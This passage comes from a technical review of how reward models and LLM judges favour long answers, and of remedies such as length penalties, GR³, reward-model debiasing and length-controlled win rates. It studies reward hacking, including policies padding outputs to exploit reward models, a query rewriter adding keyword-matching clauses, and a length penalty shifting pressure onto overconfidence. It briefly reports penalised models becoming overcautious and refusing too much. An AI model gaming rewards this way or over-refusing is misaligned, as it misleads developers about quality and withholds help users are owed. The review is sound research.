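A fixed penalty per token makes more sense when the reward model's length bias is constant. If a reward model adds 0.002 points for each token, a penalty of 0.002 per token cancels the bias. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a penalty. It trains the reward model on people's choices without removing any length bias, and subtracts the penalty only when optimising the policy. This assumes that the reward model overvalues each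 token by the same amount on every question. If it overvalues length in casual conversation but not in technical explanations, a single penalty will be too low for conversation or too high for explanations.

### Charging only correct answers

A better design for pass-or-fail rewards charges for length only when the answer is correct. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$R(y)=\begin{cases}1-\gamma|y| & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

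If $\gamma$ is small enough that the length penalty stays below 1, every correct answer receives a higher reward than every wrong one. When every answer in a group is wrong, the reward also does not favor shorter answers.

Accuracy often still falls, and *Think Dense, Not Long* identifies two flaws. First, wrong answers receive no length penalty, which lowers the group's average penalty. If a quarter of the answers are correct, the average is a quarter of a typical correct answer's penalty, so even a correct answer of ordinary length is penalized more than average. Second, the penalty rate is the same for every question, whether a solution needs 200 tokens or 5,000.

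GRPO creates a further difficulty on easy questions. If all eight answers in a group are correct, four with 1,000 tokens and four with 3,000, normalisation gives the short answers an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, whether $\gamma$ is 0.0001 or a hundred times smaller. Training then discourages the long correct answers as strongly as it would wrong answers in a group where half the answers were correct.

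Several methods adjust the length penalty for each question. The adaptive length penalty (ALP), which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes, measures a question's difficulty by the share of sampled answers that are correct. ALP applies the full penalty to a question the model always gets right and an eighth of it to a question the model gets right once in eight tries.

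*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists two other designs. A mastery-gated penalty applies only when every sampled answer to a question is correct, and depends on the median and maximum lengths of those answers. LASER-DE gives a bonus to correct answers within a length threshold and to wrong answers that exceed it, which encourages the model to keep working on problems it hasn't solved.

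The reward in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) favours shorter or longer answers depending on which reasoning length is more accurate for each question. It subtracts the answer's length, as a fraction of the maximum, when shorter reasoning is more accurate, and adds it when longer reasoning is. A correct answer still scores at least as high as any wrong one. However, when longer reasoning is favoured, longer wrong answers score higher than shorter ones, so the model could learn to pad wrong answers.

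All of these methods penalize the output as a whole. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead distributes the penalty over the reasoning steps. It measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each step, and credits a step only if it raises that probability above its previous maximum. Steps without credit receive more of the penalty. This targets repetition well, but a useful arithmetic check may also receive no credit, because it confirms an answer the model already considered likely.

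### Limits and reference lengths

*DAPO* charges only answers that come close to the maximum length. With $T$ for the maximum and $C$ for the width of a buffer below it, the penalty, which Li and colleagues reproduce, is

$$S(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le T-C,\\[2pt] \dfrac{T-C-|y|}{C} & T-C<|y|\le T,\\[4pt] -1 & |y|>T.\end{cases}$$

With a maximum of 20,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, an answer of 16,000 tokens receives no penalty, one of 18,000 loses half a point and one over 20,000 loses a full point. The penalty increases gradually, so the model gets a signal before it reaches the limit. This does little to encourage concise answers, because an answer of 15,000 tokens is penalized no more than one of 1,500.

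A much lower limit makes outputs concise but reduces accuracy, mostly on hard problems. Li and colleagues trained a small reasoning model that got no credit for correct answers longer than 4,000 tokens. On MATH-500, it scored 86.5%, close to the 87.2% of ordinary GRPO, while using a quarter as many tokens. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 32.5%, compared with 41.0% for ordinary GRPO.

A reference answer can supply a limit suited to each question. *Read Before You Use* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, adds a penalty of

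$$-\frac{1}{2}\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,L-2G)}{2G}\right)$$

to a correctness score between 0 and 1, where $L$ is the number of words in the answer and $G$ the number in the reference. If the reference has 10 words, the model can write 20 without charge, loses a quarter of a point at 30 and loses half a point at 40 or more. Because the penalty stops there, a fully correct answer always beats a completely wrong one. It can still tie with a short answer that is half right.

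This approach assumes that the reference has about the right length, and *How2Everything* (2026) shows how much can depend on that assumption. The paper trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with an extra reward for staying close to the length of a reference. With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 97 tokens per output and scored 48.6 on the benchmark. In a preliminary run without it, the model averaged 149 tokens and scored 67.0. The paper attributes the higher score to verbosity. That may be correct, but the figures alone don't prove it, since 50 extra tokens are enough to add a missing step.

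Cutting off long outputs before scoring them can hide verbosity. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries, whose reward used only the part of each query within a length cap, so text beyond the cap was not penalized. Within the cap, the model added clauses that covered several possible meanings, which scored well because they matched more keywords. The developers then multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks as the query grows past a target length, and by another factor whenever the cap cuts the query off.

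### Rescaling rewards within a group

Multiplication is also the basis of GR³ (group relative reward rescaling), which Li and colleagues propose as a general remedy. For answer $i$ in a group, the new reward is

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the group and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha=0.33$, the value for mathematics, a correct answer of average length scores 0.75. One of half that length scores 0.86, and one of twice that length scores 0.60. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length. On a hard question, where the whole group writes at length, a long answer costs no more than a short one does on an easy question.

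For pass-or-fail rewards, multiplying the reward by a length penalty amounts to penalizing only correct answers. The two methods differ when a reward model is used, because its continuous scores have no clear boundary between right and wrong. Li and colleagues tried penalizing only answers that scored above a threshold. At every threshold they tested, the policy earned less reward than with ordinary GRPO, and its answers became shorter than before training.

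Multiplying rewards to penalize length works only if they aren't negative, because shrinking a negative score toward zero would raise the rewards of long, bad answers. In the chat experiments, a sigmoid function avoids this by turning the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score into a number between 0 and 1.

The table shows results for two chat models on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval, whose score corrects for length.

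| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

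GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, while GR³ added only 7 tokens and scored higher. This is strong evidence that the model didn't need the extra length, because these Arena-Hard scores don't correct for length and probably favoured GRPO's long answers. GRPO lowered the smaller model's AlpacaEval score while making its answers almost three times as long.

These experiments used one of the Skywork reward models that scored padded mathematics solutions lower in Fein and colleagues' test. Training with it still doubled the length of chat answers, so a reward model can penalise obvious padding and still encourage verbosity.

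The chat experiments used an $\alpha$ of 0.00133, so an answer twice as long as average lost about 0.1% more of its reward than one of average length. This small penalty probably had a large effect because the sigmoid shrinks the differences between high scores. If two answers score 2 and 3 points above the reference, their rewards are 0.88 and 0.95, and the length penalty hardly matters. If they score 8 and 9 points above it, their rewards differ by only 0.0002, and the penalty can decide which answer gets the higher reward. This would fit what happened during training, when answers first grew longer as quality improved and then became shorter.

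A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 60.1% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, when trained with GR³ and 57.1% when trained with GRPO. Its outputs averaged 7,923 tokens with GR³ and 11,079 with GRPO. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter outputs concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model used almost a third fewer tokens with GR³ than with GRPO but scored slightly lower, at 41.6% compared with 42.4%.

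The researchers set the penalty strength $\alpha$ to the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always stayed at or above the group's mean reward. With $\alpha=1$, training mainly shortened the outputs and improved accuracy much less. Even with a small $\alpha$, some long correct answers get negative advantages when nearly the whole group is correct.

GR³ leaves a group out of training when every answer in it has the top score, whereas the mastery-gated penalty applies only to such groups. These groups come from the questions on which the model least needs extra reasoning, so they may offer the best chance to save tokens. Even without training on them, GR³ cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average output on MATH-500 to 1,764 tokens, compared with 5,006 for GRPO. Learning to write less on harder questions seems to shorten the model's answers to easy ones too.

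Penalizing answers for their length relative to others in a group can also reduce accuracy. A method by Arora and Zanette measures how many standard deviations an answer is from the group's average length. On an easy question, where the standard deviation might be only 5 tokens, 10 extra tokens would receive the same penalty as 4,000 extra tokens on a hard question with a standard deviation of 2,000. In Li and colleagues' tests, a model trained this way kept its accuracy on the 2024 AIME but fell to between 60% and 76% on the easier MATH-500. When asked to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees, it wrote one line of faulty working and gave a wrong answer.

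### Separating length from quality in the reward model

In RLHF, developers can try to remove the preference for length before they train the policy. *ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, and trains both on the same human choices, encouraging the length head to follow length and the quality head to ignore it. It then discards the length head and uses only the quality head to score answers during reinforcement learning. This assumes that the part of people's preferences that follows length isn't worth keeping. If longer answers in the data are often better because they explain more, the quality head has to detect the explanation without using length as a clue.

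Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, use two networks instead, in a method called product of experts. The main network has 7 billion parameters. The other, meant to learn only the bias, has 560 million, a higher learning rate and random noise in its input, which obscures the meaning of the text. Training multiplies their scores:

$$\hat{r}(x,y)\ \propto\ r_{\text{main}}(x,y)\cdot r_{\text{bias}}(x,y).$$

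If the small network already accounts for length, the main network gains little by learning it too. The researchers then drop the small network and train the policy using only the main network.

The method reduced the bias without removing it. For a model based on Alpaca, ordinary PPO raised average length from 513 to 689, while PPO with the corrected reward raised it to 586. The corrected version won 57% of human comparisons against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win, though the sample was limited. In one reward model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24.

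The results cast some doubt on the method's assumption that a small network with noisy input will learn length and little else. In tests with models of different sizes, the bias network's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 56.4% to 66.7% as the models grew, always within one percentage point of the main network's. A rule based only on length wouldn't improve with model size, so the bias network had probably learned some signs of quality, which the method then discouraged the main network from learning.

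Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a term to the reward model's loss that makes rewards look alike at every length. They sort answers into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}),$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$ and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. Wang and colleagues justify this with a causal argument. If changing only an answer's length should never change its reward, then reward and length should be statistically independent. But independence doesn't guarantee that the reward model ignores length in any particular case.

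The term also requires long and short answers to be equally good on average, which is false if people write more when they have more to say. A second version compares the bins separately among preferred and rejected answers. This requires a weaker assumption, because long answers can still earn more on average if people preferred them more often. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, both versions gave a better balance between win rate and length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

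Calibration after training avoids changing the reward model at all. A program scores many answers, estimates the average reward $b$ at each length, and subtracts it:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y)=r(x,y)-b(|y|).$$

This treats the whole average relation between length and reward as bias. It also combines answers to many different prompts, whereas a policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues point out that removing the overall correlation may therefore leave a bias in those comparisons.

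### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model from the inside. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, before it computes a score. The researchers took pairs of correct solutions to the same mathematics problem, one concise and one padded, and averaged the activations of each kind. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents verbosity. They then remove that component from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of every new answer:

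$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

The table shows how often five reward models scored a correct solution above a wrong one, before and after this change.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
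| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The correction greatly reduced the undue penalty on padded solutions in three of the newer models, with almost no loss on concise ones, but it barely helped Skywork-Llama-8B. It also removed DeBERTa's strong preference for padding. DeBERTa then did slightly worse than guessing on both padded and concise solutions, so its earlier 83.7% had come from length and not from any ability to judge mathematics.

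This method assumes that a single direction captures most of the length bias and carries little information about quality, which is a narrower assumption than independence between length and reward. The direction should represent length that adds nothing to correctness, because both solutions in each pair are correct. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, which suggests that the correction removed little of value.

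Fein and colleagues also used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers. On chat prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the chosen answers had a higher length-controlled win rate for four of the five models. The method outperformed a calibration method that subtracts the average effect of length on both measures. However, they built a new direction from chat answers for these prompts, because a direction learned from one kind of text may not suit another. They didn't train a policy on the corrected rewards. That would be a harder test, because the policy could learn to produce other features of long answers that the reward model still scores highly.

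### How long reasoning should be

Length penalties seem to work best when they leave reasoning at an intermediate length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters under penalties of different types and strengths. In many cases, accuracy rose with average length to a peak, then levelled off or declined.

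The pattern was clearest for Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME. The best policy trained with ALP scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the policy trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The smallest model showed the same pattern under three different penalties and in both mathematics and programming. Qwen3-1.7B was a partial exception because its unpenalised version matched or slightly exceeded the best penalised one.

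To find out why, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem, checked whether the most common one was correct, and measured how many samples differed from it. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 4 of 10 attempts and a different wrong answer in each of the other 6. Its most common answer is correct, but a single attempt succeeds only 40% of the time.

Too little and too much reasoning caused different failures. Policies with very short outputs often gave inconsistent answers across attempts, and their most common answer was wrong more often. As outputs got longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems. Beyond a certain length, though, individual attempts differed from the most common answer more often, which eventually cancelled the gain. The best length may therefore depend on how people use the model. Someone who samples many answers and takes the most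 common one could benefit from longer reasoning than someone who asks once, though this would take much more compute.

In these results, the best length depended on the model and the problems, and finding it required training many versions of the model. The policies also differed in more than length, so a mild penalty may have helped partly by improving what the model learned. Larger models may behave differently. The trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* gained very little from its longest mode but didn't get worse.

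### Letting users choose the length

Instead of one length for everyone, a model can learn to follow a target in the prompt. In a method called L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, the prompt includes an instruction such as "Think for n tokens", and the reward depends on how closely the model follows it. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* gives two versions. L1-Exact subtracts a charge for missing the target $T$ in either direction:

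$$R(y)-\alpha\big||y|-T\big|.$$

The penalty applies to wrong answers too, so this version has the same weakness as a fixed length penalty. With $\alpha=0.0003$, a correct answer that misses the target by 4,000 tokens scores −0.2, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length scores 0. An exact target also encourages padding short answers with repetition, as *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* warns.

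L1-Max treats the target as an upper limit and pays only for correct answers:

$$\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is correct}]\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(T-|y|)+\delta,\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* prints the difference as $|y|-T$, which would reward answers for exceeding the limit. With $\alpha=0.001$ and $\delta=0.5$, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.5 at the limit, 1 if it is 500 tokens shorter and 0 if it is 500 tokens longer. Shortening the answer further does not raise the reward, so training does not push the model to cut its reasoning to the minimum.

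Both versions leave the choice of length to the user, who may not know how much reasoning a problem needs. A limit that is too low will produce the same errors as a penalty that is too high.

Mistral's documentation for its *Ministral 3* (2026) models describes controlling length through training and the choice of model, not through an adjustable setting. Mistral released an instruction-following version and a reasoning version at each of three sizes, so a user who wants short answers can choose the instruction-following one. Mistral also tried to lengthen the instruction-following models' reasoning by adding long worked solutions to their fine-tuning data. Scores in science and mathematics rose, but the models' answers also began to include second-guessing, backtracking and long internal monologues, which Mistral considered unnatural in a general chat model.

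In Mistral's preference training, an answer that loops endlessly automatically loses the comparison. For the reasoning models, the developers also remove the reasoning before the reward model compares two answers, so any length bias in the reward model can directly affect only the part that users read.

During reinforcement learning, many outputs from Mistral's models reached the limit of 32,000 tokens before they were complete. Mistral raised the limit to 80,000, and performance improved because the models could finish their work on the hardest problems.

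## How to tell whether a remedy has worked

A remedy for verbosity should remove words that readers don't need. A lower token count doesn't show that it has, because a model can also write less by leaving out explanations, warnings or correct steps. Many papers therefore also report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new model's answers to another model's. The judge is usually a language model, and these judges tend to favour long, polished answers, so a model that is still verbose can beat one that has become usefully concise.

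### What language-model judges prefer

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), Saito, Wataoka and colleagues had a small chat model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders, and a pair counted as a draw if the two verdicts differed. When the lengths differed a lot, GPT-4 almost always preferred the longer answer. That alone doesn't show bias, since the longer answers may have been better.

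The researchers then used conversations for which people had already recorded a preference, and measured how often GPT-4 disagreed with them:

$$\text{verbosity bias}=P(\text{disagrees}\mid\text{person chose the shorter})-P(\text{disagrees}\mid\text{person chose the longer}).$$

A judge scores 0 if it disagrees with people equally often whether they chose the shorter or the longer answer. GPT-4 scored 0.328, meaning it disagreed about 33 percentage points more often when the person had chosen the shorter answer. The older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

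This measure treats human choices as correct, including any human bias towards length. It can also exaggerate a judge's bias. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs that differ only in length. A judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with them 60% of the time, the best any judge could do, but its verbosity bias is 1, the maximum. Saito and colleagues point out that the measure also ignores how much the answers differ in length.

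A model that resists obvious padding may still be biased towards longer answers. In an earlier test, where answers were padded by repeating the items in a list, GPT-3.5 wrongly rated the padded answer higher more than 90% of the time and GPT-4 less than 10%. Some newer reward models also mark down padded mathematics but still favour longer chat answers.

Style may matter even more than length. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judge models to rate answers from the Arena-Hard benchmark overall and on five criteria. The table shows how closely each criterion's score followed the overall score, averaged over four judge models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

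| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The same judge gave every rating, so a good overall impression may have raised the style rating instead of the other way round. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers altered one model's answers in a single respect at a time and measured how far its benchmark score fell. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, making the answers as concise as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

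The model that shortened the answers was told to keep every factual claim, but heavy compression can still remove explanations readers would want, so some of the 63% drop may be fair. But it's hard to defend a score that falls nearly five times as much for brevity as for a prominent false statement. The judge in this experiment was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and current judges probably catch more factual errors.

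A model's score from such a judge can rise while its knowledge declines. When Feuer and colleagues applied DPO to a model fine-tuned on the Magpie dataset, its Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, but its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Two other models also gained on Arena-Hard and lost knowledge. The Magpie model improved by 5 points on safety and about 2 on following instructions, so DPO did help, though much less than a doubled score suggests.

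### Taking length out of the win rate

The best-known correction is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. It begins with ordinary comparisons, in which a judge chooses between the model's answer $y_m$ and a baseline model's answer $y_b$ to each prompt $x$. A logistic regression then predicts the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model wins on }x)=\sigma\!\left(\theta+\phi\tanh\!\left(\frac{|y_m|-|y_b|}{s}\right)+\psi\gamma_x\right).$$

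Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and $\phi$ is the effect of length. The length differences are scaled by their standard deviation, $s$, and tanh limits the influence of extreme differences. The last term accounts for how hard the prompt is for this model, where $\gamma_x$ is the prompt's difficulty and $\psi$ is the model's sensitivity to it.

After fitting the regression, the method sets the length term to zero and averages over the $N$ prompts:

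$$\text{length-controlled win rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\sigma(\theta+\psi\gamma_x).$$

The result estimates how often the model would win if each of its answers were as long as the baseline's. Nobody writes or judges such answers, so the estimate can be no more accurate than the regression.

Suppose a model has $\theta=0$ and $\phi=0.8$, and the prompt term is left out. On a prompt where its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $0.8\times0.76\approx0.61$, and the model's predicted chance of winning is 65%. Setting the length term to zero lowers that chance to 50%, so the whole advantage came from length. The same correction raises the win rate of a model that writes shorter answers than the baseline.

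The length correction can't distinguish padding from useful detail. Suppose a model adds a worked example to its answers on difficult prompts, and the judge prefers those answers because the example helps. The longer answers then win more often, but a judge that simply liked long answers could produce the same data. The regression will attribute at least part of the gain to length, and the correction will remove that part.

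The correction also has no terms for other features that might sway a judge, such as bold text, lists or a confident tone, and it only partly controls for length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a model whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the length requested in the prompt changed. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, but it still makes a gain of a few points weak evidence of improvement when two policies write answers of very different lengths.

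### Looking for words that add nothing

A more direct approach is to examine individual answers. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2025) prompts models for concise answers and classifies an answer as verbose if it could be compressed without losing information. It studies verbosity compensation, in which a model that is unsure of an answer writes more than necessary, for example by repeating the question or listing several possible answers. Models tended to be more uncertain when their answers were verbose, and verbose answers contained less of the correct answer than concise ones.

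This kind of check can find a rambling answer that an average length would not reveal, but it can misjudge hedges. "Probably 1912, though I'm not certain" is longer than "1912", and the extra words are useful if the model's confidence really is low. A test that counts only facts about the subject would count those words as padding.

For reasoning, a comparison with filler can show whether the content of the extra text matters. In one such test, the model answers the same problem from three inputs: the full reasoning, a condensed version, and the condensed version padded with meaningless filler to the original length. If accuracy is the same for all three, the extra words were unnecessary. If the full reasoning does better than both of the others, its extra content helped. If the filler version does as well as the full reasoning and better than the condensed version, the benefit came from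 the computation that the additional tokens allow.

However, filler is unusual text and may confuse a model that was never trained on it, so a drop in accuracy with filler is less informative than no drop.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Hedges are central to an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO and a recent Skywork reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from each reward for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times for 600 steps.

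They then tested the models on two sets of 1,000 questions, one from MMLU and one from TriviaQA. The MMLU questions are multiple-choice and cover many academic subjects. For TriviaQA, the model had to supply its own answer and state how likely it was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
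| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that the confidence values were useless for telling the two apart. With the stronger penalty, the model was wrong more often and slightly more confident, and its confidence values were a worse guide to which answers were correct. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems and concluded that the penalty had worked.

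Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts training pressure onto another feature that the reward model overvalues. In their explanation, reward models tend to score confident wording above hedged wording, and a length penalty further pushes the policy to drop hedges because they add tokens. They didn't test whether this happened in their runs, which would require measuring how the reward changes with confidence among answers of equal length.

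The explanation also fits only the 4-percentage-point rise in confidence, not the larger 15-point fall in accuracy. The trivia task needs only a short answer, so missing detail is unlikely to account for that fall. The researchers didn't count refusals, which would have lowered accuracy. They consider refusals an unlikely cause because rescaling the confidence values can't change accuracy, but that doesn't rule them out.

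The size of the drop is uncertain too. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. At $\lambda=4$ it runs from 0.47 to 0.57, so that setting may not have lowered accuracy.

Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens to the average answer. The weaker penalty roughly reversed this growth, while the stronger one, which did the clear damage, cut answers well below their original length. The experiment is therefore better evidence against excessive penalties than against length penalties in general.

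It also covers only one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. Lamparth and colleagues cite some supporting work by Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a length penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The win rate of the penalised policy still declined late in training. Those models became overcautious and refused too much, which is almost the opposite of overconfidence, though the evidence for this is examples rather than measurements. Side effects can therefore occur in somewhat larger models, but neither study shows how common they are or which ones to expect.

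### Why tests on fixed answers can miss the damage

Reward-model benchmarks use answers written or collected in advance, whereas a policy in training writes new answers and moves towards whichever of them score highest. The effect of removing a reward for length therefore depends on what other features that policy's longer answers tend to have.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simplified model in which three numbers describe each answer. One can read them as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds all three, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length from the sum. If the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward gives the three numbers weights $c$, the optimal policy has mean $\Sigma c/\beta$. Changing the weight on length from 1 to 0 shifts the other averages by

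$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})}{\beta}.$$

The table applies these formulas to four starting models with $\beta=1$.

| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
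| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same reward model, correction and benchmark, so any score computed on the benchmark's answers must also be the same, even if the testers know each answer's true quality. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't change this. If confident answers are usually shorter than hedged ones, the first covariance is negative and confidence rises, as it did in the GRPO experiment.

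The theorem assumes that the policy reaches its exact optimum and that the benchmark's answers don't come from the starting model. If the answers do come from that model, and $\beta$ is known, testers can weight each answer by $\exp(R/\beta)$ to estimate what the trained policy would do. This works poorly when the trained policy often gives answers that the starting model rarely gives.

The theorem shows that these four outcomes are possible, not that they are equally likely. It also counts any increase or decrease in another unwanted feature as substitution or a side effect. In the second row, for example, confidence falls, which many users of an overconfident model would welcome.

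Reward-model benchmarks have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the results of optimisation was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Correlations of this size make benchmarks useful for ruling out bad reward models, but not for confirming that a model is good.

One calibration method subtracts the average reward at each length. In tests with real reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to chat prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a policy chooses between, the correlation grew slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

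When five corrected reward models each chose the best of 64 chat answers, two made slightly better choices than before correction, two made slightly worse ones and one showed no clear change. For one of the two that got worse, accuracy at choosing mathematics solutions also fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### What thirty published remedies left out

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning, most of which concerned length. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the reviewers' own tests. Twelve reported better answers from the trained or selected policy, but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the remedy's effect on answer quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the policy's answers were.

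Many of the twelve remedies may still have worked well, since the review applies a demanding standard that its authors had only just proposed.

The measured effect of a remedy can depend on the judge. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate for summaries fell from about 56% to 45% in one setting. They described the change as statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. GPT-4 judged the summaries without a correction for length, so some of the drop may reflect its bias toward longer text.

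### What to measure

The main recommendation is to test the answers that a policy produces under the corrected reward, and compare them with answers produced under the original one. A short training run or best-of-$n$ sampling is enough for a first check. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting:

- the quality of the answers, using a judge or test that is independent of the reward
- changes in length, stated confidence and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
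- results from at least two starting models of different origins
- the spread of reward scores on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction.

The spread of the rewards matters because a correction that removes a bias can also shrink the rewards. Smaller rewards act like a stronger KL penalty, so the policy may improve less for reasons unrelated to length.

Sycophancy is on the list because it may be linked to length. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A reward for brevity could therefore favour agreement. This is only a correlation, though, and sycophancy didn't clearly change in the GRPO experiment.

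Measuring these features requires a list of what to look for, and a policy can always exploit something that isn't on it. Quality is even harder to measure. The researchers prove that their measurements can distinguish the four outcomes, but this follows almost directly from their definitions and assumes that the true quality of the answers is known. In practice, the best substitute is a test with checkable answers. It should include questions the model answers in its own words, since multiple-choice questions did not reveal the damage in the GRPO experiment.

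Trying the correction at several strengths can also show what went wrong. If a weaker version improves quality and the full version reduces it, the correction was too strong. If every strength reduces quality, the text it removed probably contained useful information. A developer who mainly wants to save tokens can use the same results to find the strongest penalty that doesn't reduce accuracy.
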